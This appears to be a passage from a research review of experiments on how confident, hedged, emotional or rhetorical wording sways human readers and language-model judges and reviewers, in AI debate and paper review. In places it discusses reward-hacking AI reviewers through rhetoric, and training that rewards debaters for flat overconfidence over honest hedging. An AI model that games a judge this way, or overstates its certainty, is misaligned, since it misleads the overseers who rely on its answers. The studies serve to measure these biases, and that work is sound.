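It is reasonable for readers to trust confidently worded answers more if the wording is a good guide to accuracy. If an AI system's answers are right 90% of the time when worded confidently and 50% of the time when worded uncertainly, readers who ignore the difference lose useful information. Experiments that assign the wording at random remove any link between wording and accuracy, so they can make a reasonable habit look like a mistake.

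The matched-wording results from Steyvers and colleagues support this defense. Readers' tendency to follow confident wording helped them when the wording reflected the model's own probability. The results for length are less reassuring. Because the researchers also assigned length at random, their experiment can't show whether longer AI answers are usually more accurate. But readers who trusted the long explanations more could read the full reasoning, and it did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

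In the texts that Hosking and colleagues collected, a confident tone was a poor guide to accuracy and may have been misleading. They found factual errors in 24.6% of assertive texts and 12.5% of cautious ones, but they checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference could be due to chance. The models had also been instructed to sound sure or unsure, regardless of whether their answers were likely to be correct.

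Models that choose their own level of certainty are a better test. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer thousands of exam questions and say how certain they were. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it expressed strong certainty, and about 15% of those answers were wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate at every level of certainty, and the smaller one got 49% of its strongly certain answers wrong. Confident wording from these three models gave readers little information about whether an answer was right, though newer models may do better.

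In one test, Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI response, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the response or look up the answer. Participants chose to rely on strongly certain openings about 65% of the time. They relied even more on plain openings such as "The answer is..." than on openings with boosters, words like "definitely". Removing boosters from AI answers would therefore not be enough to make readers cautious.

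The experiment by Park and colleagues provides little evidence about whether following tone is reasonable. Tone was unrelated to errors, but each person saw only one example and so could not discover this. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues learned after every decision whether they had been right. This feedback may be one reason persuasive language did not make them rely more on the predictions, although the study did not test this.

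Debate training that rewards confidence could make confident wording a worse guide, even if it starts out as a good one. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Llama 2, a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. At the same quality rating, its texts were more assertive than those of Command 52B, which had no such training. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

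## The same political argument with more or less emotion

Emotional tone raises the same problem as confidence, because an emotional speech and a calm one usually differ in content too. *Predicting Convincingness in Political Speech* (Verma, Marreddy and Mehler, 2026) found that positive emotions in American campaign speeches correlated with higher scores from a model trained to rate convincingness. The study compared the speeches as delivered, so the politicians may have used more positive language for their better arguments.

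In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite arguments, most of them from parliamentary debates, to change how emotional they were. They then had people and 11 language models make the same comparisons.

### Ranking each rewrite against another argument

Each test starts with two arguments that take the same side on the same topic but make different points. One, E, is emotional and the other, N, is not. In one example, two speeches from the British parliament support housing Ukrainian refugees. E describes "a tidal wave of solidarity and generosity", while N lists the government's measures and explains who can sponsor a refugee.

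GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of E (E−) and a more emotional version of N (N+). Judges then saw four pairs: E and N, E− and N, E and N+, and E− and N+. For each pair, they chose the more convincing argument or rated the two as equally convincing.

The judges never compared E directly with E−. When two texts differ only in emotion, people may judge them by what they already believe about emotion in arguments, such as that it is manipulative. N contains different points, so a judge comparing it with E− has something else to weigh. Chen and Eger used the verdict on the original pair as the baseline and looked for changes from it.

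In all three new pairs, the first argument has lost emotion relative to the second, because E became calmer, N became more emotional, or both. If the first argument falls in the ranking, the case is positive, since emotion and convincingness moved together. If it rises, the case is negative. If the ranking stays the same, the case is consistent. The verdicts in this example are invented:

| Pair | More convincing | Case |
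|---|---|---|
| E and N | E | Anchor |
| E− and N | Equal | Positive |
| E and N+ | E | Consistent |
| E− and N+ | N+ | Positive |

Two-thirds of this judge's answers are positive and one-third are consistent. Averaging these shares over all tests gives the overall rates. A judge who began with a tie and then preferred E− to N would have produced a negative case.

Rankings are a coarse measure, so a consistent case doesn't prove that emotion had no influence. A judge who thinks E is far better than N will still rank E− first if E− is only slightly less appealing than E. And if N starts out ahead, E can't rank any lower, so a benefit from emotion can't show up.

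### How well the rewriting worked

Chen and Eger ran 250 of these tests, 50 from each of five collections in English and German. Five people judged each batch of five tests. The judges were students and crowdworkers. Chen and Eger discarded the answers of the 38% of crowdworkers who failed at least two of three attention checks.

Three crowdworkers compared each of 50 rewrites with its original to check whether the content had changed. The average similarity rating was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences and 5 meant identical content in a different style. This average is good, but individual rewrites could still have lost something important.

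Both examples that Chen and Eger print in full lost evidence. In E, a Ukrainian association in Britain "has received millions in donations", while E− has only "financial contributions". E− is also about half as long, although the prompt asked for a similar length. The other example is an unemotional German argument that sharks can get cancer, which includes the fact that scientists have already found cancer in sharks. GPT-4o left this fact out of the emotional version and added phrases about majestic, misunderstood animals.

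Chen and Eger present the refugee example as a case where emotion helped and the shark example as one where it hurt. The missing evidence could explain either result.

For the manipulation check, the judges also said which argument in each pair stirred stronger emotions in them. An argument's emotion score is the share of its comparisons in which judges picked it, minus the share in which they picked the other argument. The table shows how much the rewriting changed these scores.

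| Collection | From E to E− | From N to N+ |
|---|---|---|
| British debates on animal and family bills | −0.36 | +0.48 |
| British debates on war and migration | −0.36 | +0.32 |
| German debates on war and migration | −0.70 | +0.44 |
| English debate website | −0.12 | +0.48 |
| German arguments about factual statements | −0.08 | +0.68 |

The scores always moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o barely lowered the emotion in the website arguments and the factual ones, perhaps because they had little to begin with. Results for those two collections therefore depend mainly on the effect of adding emotion to N.

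### Different results for politics and factual questions

People's rankings stayed the same in about 54 to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. In the parliamentary debates, positive cases exceeded negative ones by about 8 percentage points on average. On the debate website, positive and negative cases each made up about 18% of the total. In the German factual arguments, negative cases were more common than positive ones, at 30% compared with 14%.

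The average for the parliamentary debates may combine very different results from different collections. For the debates on war and migration, Chen and Eger report 56% consistent and 25% positive in English, and 60% consistent and 20% positive in German. That leaves 19% negative in English and 20% in German. On these rounded figures, emotion had a small advantage in the British debates and almost none in the German ones. The debates on animal and family bills would then account for most of the 8 points.

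Chen and Eger suggest that emotion did badly in the factual arguments because such topics call for evidence. This is plausible, and it would be good news for AI debates about matters of fact. But if GPT-4o often cut facts to make room for emotion, as in the shark example, judges may have marked the rewrites down for the missing facts. A similarity check on all the factual rewrites would help settle this, since only ten of the 50 pairs in the content check came from this collection.

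### How often would the rankings have changed anyway?

Chen and Eger report no test in which anyone judged the same unaltered pair twice, so it is unknown how many rankings would have changed without GPT-4o's rewriting.

The judges' low agreement suggests that the number could be large. All five chose the same answer for only about 10% of pairs. At least three agreed on about 78%, but five people picking at random from three answers would reach such a majority 63% of the time.

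Chen and Eger calculated the rates for each judge separately, so disagreement between judges does not by itself distort them. Two judges with opposite but stable tastes could both be perfectly consistent. But careless or undecided judges also disagree with each other, and researchers need to ask the same person again to tell these cases apart. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a test.

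In the British debates on war and migration, 44% of verdicts changed. If judges would have changed 30% of their verdicts on unaltered pairs, for example, emotion might explain less than half of those changes. As with decision flips, the difference between the positive and negative rates is better evidence of a systematic effect than the overall rate of change.

Even the gap is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent comparisons. All three new verdicts are compared with the same verdict on the original pair, so one careless answer about that pair can create three false changes. Rankings may also look more stable than they were, because judges who recognized an argument may have repeated an earlier verdict. Each judge saw all four pairs from a test in a batch of 20, and so saw each version twice.

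GPT-4o's general writing habits could also have changed verdicts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models revising essays on self-driving cars added positive and trust-related words even when asked for a general revision. Chen and Eger had no neutral rewrite for comparison, but their design partly protects against this problem. If people like GPT-4o's prose, E− will do better against N, and N+ will do better against E. The first gain counts as negative and the second as positive, so they tend to cancel out in the gap.

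### The same comparisons with language models as judges

The 11 models came from four families and are now several generations old. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, which had also produced the rewrites. Each model judged every pair five times with each of three prompts, and Chen and Eger used the majority verdict.

The models' overall rates were similar to people's. Their rankings stayed the same in about 48 to 68% of cases, and positive cases outnumbered negative ones for every model except one with 7 billion parameters. But the direction could depend on the prompt. When a prompt included a sample answer that praised one argument for its statistics and criticized the other for logical fallacies, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model had more negative cases than positive ones.

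The models predicted individual human verdicts poorly. Chen and Eger measured this with the macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each possible answer and averages over the answers. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. Chen and Eger give a range of 0.32 to 0.49, but their full results include scores as low as 0.27. These scores are for the best of three prompts for each model. The models did no better at predicting whether a case was positive, negative or consistent, with a top score of 0.45.

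Part of the problem was that the models had to match the majority verdict of five people who often disagreed, and no model can predict the random part of that verdict. Comparing each person with the other four would have given a fairer standard. The similar overall rates don't show that models and people judge alike, since a model and a person can each change 40% of their rankings without changing the same ones.

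Models have a baseline rate of random changes too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each, and its verdicts changed at an average rate of 6.4% even on settings meant to minimize randomness. For the 10 pairs with any change in verdict, the rate was 32.2%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable of three models on one benchmark gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs, as Chen and Eger did, removes some of this noise, although the small models that Yagubyan tested needed more than five runs on average.

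### Later experiments with emotional rewrites

Emotional wording can make errors harder to spot while barely making an argument more convincing. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took 200 short arguments containing a known fallacy and had four language models write 800 emotional versions. In an earlier trial with eight models, 89% of the rewrites had kept the faulty reasoning. Three people read each argument, named any fallacy they saw, and rated how convincing the argument was.

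The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. But the readers' F1 score for naming the fallacy fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, and the share of arguments in which they found any fallacy fell from about 91% to 86%. Park and colleagues similarly found that confident wording made people report fewer errors without making them agree more.

Rewrites that used emotionally loaded words but left the rest of the argument mostly unchanged lowered the F1 score to 0.47 and made the arguments, if anything, slightly less convincing. Adding a personal story raised convincingness the most, but a story can also serve as extra evidence. The arguments were very weak, with 59% of all ratings at the lowest point of the scale, so the results may not apply to better ones.

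Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, reduced the emotion instead. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal American channel MSNBC and had the model o3-mini replace charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 Republicans in the experiment saw only one version of each headline. Their trust was 0.05 points higher on a 7-point scale with the milder wording (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17). The wording made no clear difference to their willingness to consider the writer's view.

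The rewriting may have been too subtle. People who saw both versions side by side rated the milder one as less biased against conservatives (59.4 versus 63.1 out of 100), but the experiment's participants noticed no clear difference. This supports the reasoning behind the anchor method, since a direct comparison can help readers notice a difference they would otherwise miss.

Feroz and Kunst also had language models play the same 176 Republicans, using each person's background and attitudes. The milder wording raised trust by 0.27 points among the readers simulated by o3-mini, and five other models also predicted effects that the real readers did not show. Researchers who test emotional wording only on simulated people could therefore find an effect where there is none.

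In a second experiment, broader rewriting did increase conservatives' trust. But it made one headline's claim weaker as well as calmer. The original headline called a policy "a license to discriminate", while the new one said that some people viewed it that way.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports another difference between models and people. The researchers added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of morally disputed actions. On a 7-point scale of acceptability, positive emotions raised one small model's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the changes were only 0.12 and 0.24 points. Four people who rated 100 of the situations gave both emotional versions slightly higher ratings than the original, on average. But the phrases also add a fact about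 the state of mind of the person acting, so the experiment doesn't isolate tone.

People don't seem to treat strong emotion as a fault in itself. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, asked people how justified an argument's emotional appeal was, given some background information. In 893 comparisons between arguments with the same background, people rated the more emotional one lower only 20.7% of the time. The ratings depended more on whether the emotion's strength matched the seriousness of the situation.

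## The same research paper written confidently or cautiously

Research papers give reviewers more evidence to check than headlines or short speeches do, because they include the methods and results behind each claim. Even so, in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, all six language models acting as reviewers gave higher average ratings to the confident versions of papers than to the cautious ones. The gap seems to come mostly from a penalty for hedges, with little reward for boosters.

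### What the rewriting changed

The 504 papers were submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote them section by section. The researchers told it to keep all claims, numbers, citations and technical terms, keep the length about the same, and leave the certainty of statements about earlier research unchanged.

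The researchers demonstrated the method on their own paper. One sentence originally reported that decision flips "predominantly favor" the confident version. This became "flips clearly favor the high-confidence version" in the confident rewrite and "flips tend to favor the high-confidence version" in the cautious one. All three wordings report the same pattern, although "predominantly" and "clearly" mean slightly different things.

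Another sentence changed more. In the original, a rewrite "should preserve" the paper's scientific content. In the confident version, it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a claim of success. The cautious version keeps "should" and adds "as far as possible", which weakens the requirement.

Across all the papers, the cautious versions differed from the originals much more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per thousand words. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters, and the confident ones had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters.

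The researchers' checks of content equivalence gave different impressions of how well the cautious versions had kept the content:

| Version | Embedding similarity | Factual consistency | Consistency without hedges and boosters | Sentences left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 80.2% |
| Cautious | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.935 | 71.9% |
| Native-like English | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 57.1% |
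| Non-native-like English | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 66.9% |

Embedding similarity compares numerical summaries of what each passage is about. Changing "improves" to "may improve" in a passage about protein folding doesn't change its topic, so this score hardly changes. The factual consistency score estimates whether the statements in one text support those in the other. "May improve" does not support "improves", so hedges lower this score.

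Removing hedges and boosters before scoring raised the cautious versions' score from 0.895 to 0.935, which closed just over half of the gap with the confident versions. Other cautious phrases, such as "seeking to preserve" in place of "preserving", may account for some of the remaining gap.

This explains much of the low score but doesn't show that the content stayed the same. If "may" weakens a claim, the drop in the consistency score was correct, and deleting the word before scoring hides the change. The figures are some evidence against larger errors, such as lost results or invented findings, but they can't show whether a hedge is only a matter of style.

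### How the six reviewers responded

The researchers chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that the data could not include the conference's acceptance decisions. The last column of the table shows how much repeated ratings of the same paper varied.

| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Preference ratio | Average gap (points) | Noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
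| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Every average gap is smaller than the noise in a single rating, but an average over 504 papers is far more stable. Even for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the noisiest reviewer, chance variation between repeated reviews would typically move the average gap by only about 0.08 points, compared with the measured gap of 0.22.

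Noise also distorts the preference ratios. GLM 4.7 had the largest gap in points but a ratio of only 2.9, because its ratings varied so much that the cautious version often scored higher by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about half GLM's gap but a ratio of 7.0. Comparing that ratio with Gemini's 1.3 would suggest a much bigger difference in bias than the average gaps do.

Papers needed a rating of at least 5 to be accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average of 4.6 and the cautious ones 4.2. Because so many papers were near the cutoff, it accepted 21.0% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 15.1% and 10.1%, so most of the differences between its two decisions on a paper probably had little to do with confidence.

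Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL had almost no flips, because they rated nearly everything well above 5. Gemma's average fell from 7.2 for confident papers to 6.7 for cautious ones. A conference that relied on Gemma would need a higher cutoff, and many more decisions might then depend on the wording.

The models also scored each paper's soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4. Confident wording raised the first three scores for all six models, but only three models rated the confident papers as significantly clearer. The models seem to have treated confidence as a sign of better science, because clarity should have changed the most consistently if confident prose had only been easier to read.

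The reviewing instructions could have encouraged this, since they included a warning against giving vague sections the benefit of the doubt. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues dropped that warning, along with most of the other guidance, when they retested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 126 papers. The preference ratio was 8.8, compared with 9.0 under the full instructions.

The preference appeared for both good and bad papers, using the conference's decisions as a rough measure of quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 44% of accepted papers and 37% of rejected ones, while the figures for Gemma 3 were 50% and 54%. These results give little support to the idea, suggested by the scanner experiment, that hesitant language harms strong arguments more than weak ones.

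A model can also agree well with human reviewers and still respond to tone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average human rating of the original papers than individual human reviewers did (0.882 versus 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it had the highest preference ratio of the six models. Because human reviewers often disagree, a model that gives mostly middling ratings can do well on this kind of measure.

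### Confidence compared with fluency

If the models simply liked polished writing, they should also have preferred papers in more native-like English. The researchers tested this with their second pair of rewrites, both of which had to be grammatical and good enough to publish. The native-like version used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences than the non-native-like version, which reused a smaller stock of phrases. For example, an experiment "rests on two central properties" in the native-like version and "is based on two main properties" in the other.

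The reviewers' preference ratios for the native-like version ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, and none differed significantly from an even split. Four of the six models gave the native-like papers higher scores for clarity, but this had no clear effect on their overall ratings.

These differences might have been too subtle to reveal any bias. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues deliberately biased the AI reviewers by telling them to put substantial weight on linguistic style. On the same 126 papers, the preference ratio for native-like English rose from 1.2 to 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.8 to 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 also developed significant preferences.

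For these four models, the test makes the earlier null result more convincing, because they could detect the difference when instructed to take it into account. The test is less helpful for the other two. GLM 4.7 still had a ratio of 1.0, and Qwen3 VL's ratio of 1.7 was not statistically significant. These two may not have followed the instruction, or may have failed to detect the difference in English. If so, their original results don't show that they would be fair when the difference is easier to detect.

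The researchers also compared cautious versions of papers in native-like English with confident versions in non-native-like English. All six models rated the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, and the difference was significant for four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the cautious version higher for 4%.

### A penalty for hedges

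The table gives each rewrite's average rating minus the average rating of the original papers. The originals are a rough baseline for telling whether boosters raise ratings or hedges lower them, since comparing the confident and cautious versions only with each other can't separate the two effects.

| Reviewer | Confident minus original | Cautious minus original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
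| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.55 | −0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.12 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| GLM 4.7 | −0.16 | −0.94 |

All six models rated the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, and the increases were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the originals highest.

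The 0.55-point drop in Gemini's ratings of the confident papers is hard to explain by confidence alone. Both rewrites probably got lower ratings because they also differed from the originals in some other way. For example, Claude had instructions to delete references to appendices, which the originals may have kept, and a reviewer might give a paper credit for details said to be in an appendix. Such a difference could hide a real benefit from boosters, so the comparison with the originals can't rule out that benefit.

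Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore edited hedges and boosters separately, using word lists and simple rules to keep the surrounding text unchanged. Three of the reviewers rated the results. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of papers whose edited version scored higher, then the percentage whose unedited version did.

| Edit | Rate per thousand words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
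|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boosters from confident version | 3.2 to 1.4 boosters | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add hedges to confident version | 0.7 to 7.0 hedges | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Add boosters to cautious version | 0.8 to 2.9 boosters | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding hedges made all three models rate the papers lower, by about as much as the full cautious rewrite had. The papers with added hedges kept all their boosters and had only about half as many hedges as the cautious rewrites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the version without added hedges for 39% of papers and the hedged version for 6%. In the main experiment, it had preferred the confident version for 40% and the cautious one for 6%.

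The last row is the most surprising, because adding boosters to a cautious paper lowered the ratings from all three models. If boosters worked simply by making authors sound sure of themselves, the ratings should have risen. A paper can seem inconsistent when it is "clearly" right in one clause and "may" be right in the next. Or inserting words by rule may make prose clumsy, whatever the words are.

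Clumsiness could also have inflated the penalty for added hedges. It can't explain the whole effect, because the versions Claude wrote cautiously from the start scored well below the confident ones too. A cleaner test would remove hedges from those cautious versions and see whether the ratings rose, but none of the three edits did this.

The evidence therefore points to a penalty for heavy hedging as the main cause. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), which varied six kinds of rhetoric in papers, also found that the effects of novelty and scope rhetoric were mainly penalties. The effect of a few extra hedges is unknown, because even the edited papers had nearly five times as many hedges as the originals.

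For AI debate, this would mean that a debater that already writes plainly would gain little from adding "clearly" to its arguments. But an honest debater that hedges every uncertain claim could still lose to one that states everything flatly.

### Hedged answers and other model judges

Earlier research found similar penalties in much shorter texts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used the EMBER benchmark to test five models, now several generations old. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers, and people checked the results. In one part of the test, judges saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and decided whether the other model's answer was correct.

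GPT-4o judged a set of correct answers written by GPT-4, with the reference answer provided each time. It accepted 92.7% of the plain versions, 91.2% of the boosted ones and only 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, accepted 95.0% of the plain versions but only 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged versions (88.5%) than the plain ones (86.5%).

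Hedges made both judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, more likely to mark any answer as wrong. Their accuracy on incorrect answers therefore rose, from 82.1% to 88.6% for GPT-4o and from 46.8% to 87.2% for Llama 3 8B. Some of the hedges seemed to encourage this. For example, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds like the start of a refusal.

A second part of EMBER is closer to debate. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the accuracy of two judges with hedges in only the correct answer, only the incorrect answer, both or neither.

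| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 78.9% | 93.1% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |

When both answers contained hedges, accuracy was about the same as when neither did. Accuracy fell when only the correct answer contained hedges, and it fell far more for the weaker judge. This is a concern for debate, where the side with the correct answer may be the one that admits uncertainty.

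Nine people judged hedged, plain and boosted versions of 100 answers from the first part of EMBER. They judged the hedged versions correctly 87.0% of the time and each of the other two 87.3% of the time. But they had the reference answers, so they had little reason to consider tone. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where readers had no reference answers, a model's stated uncertainty lowered their trust.

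Reward models also penalize hedging, so debaters trained with them could learn to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by changing "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer because it is less misleading, but all five significantly preferred the direct one. Their accuracy at choosing correct answers over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge.

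Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding the pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones and subtracting it. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct wording on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they had got wrong. The bias had apparently hidden some useful information about when a hedge was appropriate.

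*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier research in which reward models scored plain statements above boosted ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Most of the EMBER judges ranked the three styles in the same order.

The penalty also extends to judgments of people. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rate answers to job interview questions. They used GPT-4o to help produce confident and hedged versions, and checked by hand that the content matched. Confident answers averaged 3.276 on a five-point scale and hedged ones 2.610. They report the hedged average as 25.6% lower, but it is about 20% lower. The larger figure seems to use the hedged average as its base.

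### Human reviewers and writing style

Reviewers also respond to how papers are written, though there is little evidence about hedging. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors improve 30 economics papers by doctoral students. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and edited versions of five others, without knowing about the editing. They rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher and estimated that they were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, up from about 59%.

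The editing guide recommended removing unnecessary hedges, but it also covered simpler words, better abstracts and clearer paragraphs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The economists typically spent less than five minutes on a paper, so some of the gain may also have come from clearer introductions that helped them find the main point.

Evidence on non-native English is weaker still. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (2020), Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four abstracts. Scholars rated versions in non-standard English lower, but because of a survey error, half the participants never saw a non-standard version, and many others dropped out. The main result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive. Their non-standard versions also contained grammatical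 errors, unlike Claude's non-native-like papers.

Only one of these experiments with people varied only the hedges. Bajwa, Langer and colleagues (2019), in *What might get published in management and applied psychology?*, showed 96 reviewers and editors from leading journals an introduction with or without hedges, such as "might show" instead of "show". The hedges affected whether participants recommended publication. Bajwa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers expect papers to contain hedges, perhaps without realizing it.

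If that is right, cautious wording could help a paper with some human reviewers and hurt it with a model. But expectations probably differ between fields, and one introduction in management research is a poor guide to machine learning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared their models with human reviewers only on the original papers, so it is unknown how people would have rated the cautious versions.

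## The same research paper with six kinds of rhetoric raised or lowered

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues separately raised and lowered six features of how a paper presents its results, including how confident it sounds, how new it makes the work seem, how widely it applies the findings and which comparisons it emphasizes. Three of these features had by far the largest effects on the ratings that language models gave, but they are also the hardest to change without changing what the paper claims.

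The 120 papers came from the same 2026 conference that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used. Li and colleagues picked 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, from very weak to very strong, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then each rewrote every paper 12 times, once to raise and once to lower each of the six features, which gave 2,880 rewrites. Every rewrite started from the original paper. Five models, including GPT-5.5, reviewed the originals and the rewrites under both standard and strict instructions.

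### Six features, each moved in two directions

The sentences below are invented, but the directions follow the study's definitions.

| Feature | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing: emphasis on favorable comparisons | "Our method reaches 84%, three points above the best rival." | "Our method reaches 84%. The table lists the other methods." |
| Novelty stance: how assertively the paper presents its claims and their newness | "We introduce the first method that needs no labels." | "To our knowledge, this may be the first method that needs no labels." |
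| Scope framing: how widely the findings apply | "The method improves image classification." | "The method improves classification on the three image datasets we tested." |
| Prominence of contributions | "We make two contributions. First, ..." | The same two points come up in the running text, without an announcement. |
| Technical register: how formal and explicit the technical language is | "We minimize the expected loss over the training distribution." | "We train the model to make smaller errors on average." |
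| Vocabulary and syntax | "Notwithstanding its modest computational requirements, the method attains superior accuracy." | "The method is more accurate and needs little computing power." |

The features overlap, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a cautious novelty stance adds hedges, and a more formal register probably adds longer words. Each result therefore reflects a whole style of rewriting rather than a single linguistic feature.

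### Evidence, novelty and scope

The next table averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and both sets of instructions. The second and third columns give the change from the original paper's rating, and the fourth gives the gap between the raised and lowered versions.

| Feature | Raised | Lowered | Gap | Papers whose raised version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 | 116 of 120 |
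| Novelty stance | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 | 117 of 120 |
| Scope framing | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 | 113 of 120 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 | 79 of 120 |
| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 | 73 of 120 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 | 62 of 120 |

The last column shows that the three large gaps did not come from a few unusual papers. For vocabulary and syntax, the elaborate version scored higher for 62 papers and the simple version for 51, with 7 ties, which is close to what chance would give.

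The reviewers gave nearly every original paper a 3, 5, 6 or 8, so when a rating changed, it usually moved by one or two points. The gap for evidence framing is about as large as if 30 of every 100 papers had scored two points higher in the raised version and the other 70 had scored the same.

Cautious novelty claims and a narrow scope each lowered ratings about twice as much as bold claims and a broad scope raised them, which is consistent with the penalty for hedges. Changes in how the evidence was framed raised and lowered ratings by about the same amount.

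A rating of 6 or higher counted as a weak accept. The raised version got a weak accept more often than the lowered one, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. Counting flipped decisions without their direction would have hidden most of this difference. Under the standard instructions, more elaborate vocabulary flipped 10.3% of decisions, 62 upward and 61 downward. Emphasizing the evidence flipped 11.9%, but 94 of those went upward and 49 downward.

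### Why one direction is not enough

Ratings rose whether the rewriting made contributions more or less prominent. Some reviewers may have responded well to the rewriting itself, which is a likelier explanation than a preference for less prominent contributions. If the researchers had tested only the less prominent version, they might have concluded that authors should play down their contributions. The increase for that version is too small to prove this explanation, because its 95% confidence interval under the standard instructions runs from −0.02 to 0.13.

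The ratings from Claude Sonnet 5 are much clearer evidence that rewriting has an effect of its own. Under the standard instructions, Sonnet 5 rated all 12 kinds of GPT-5.5 rewrite lower on average than the original. Emphasizing the evidence lowered the rating by 0.31 points and playing it down lowered it by 0.44, so Sonnet 5 rated the emphatic version higher of the two. An experiment that tested only the emphatic version would have seemed to show a penalty for emphasis.

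Comparing the two versions cancels out the effects of anything they share, such as the rewriter's habits of phrasing or small repairs it makes to any text. Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice for the same reason. Neither comparison can remove the effect of a change that happens in only one direction. If a rewriter drops a useful comparison when playing down the evidence but keeps it when emphasizing the evidence, that loss becomes part of the measured difference between the versions.

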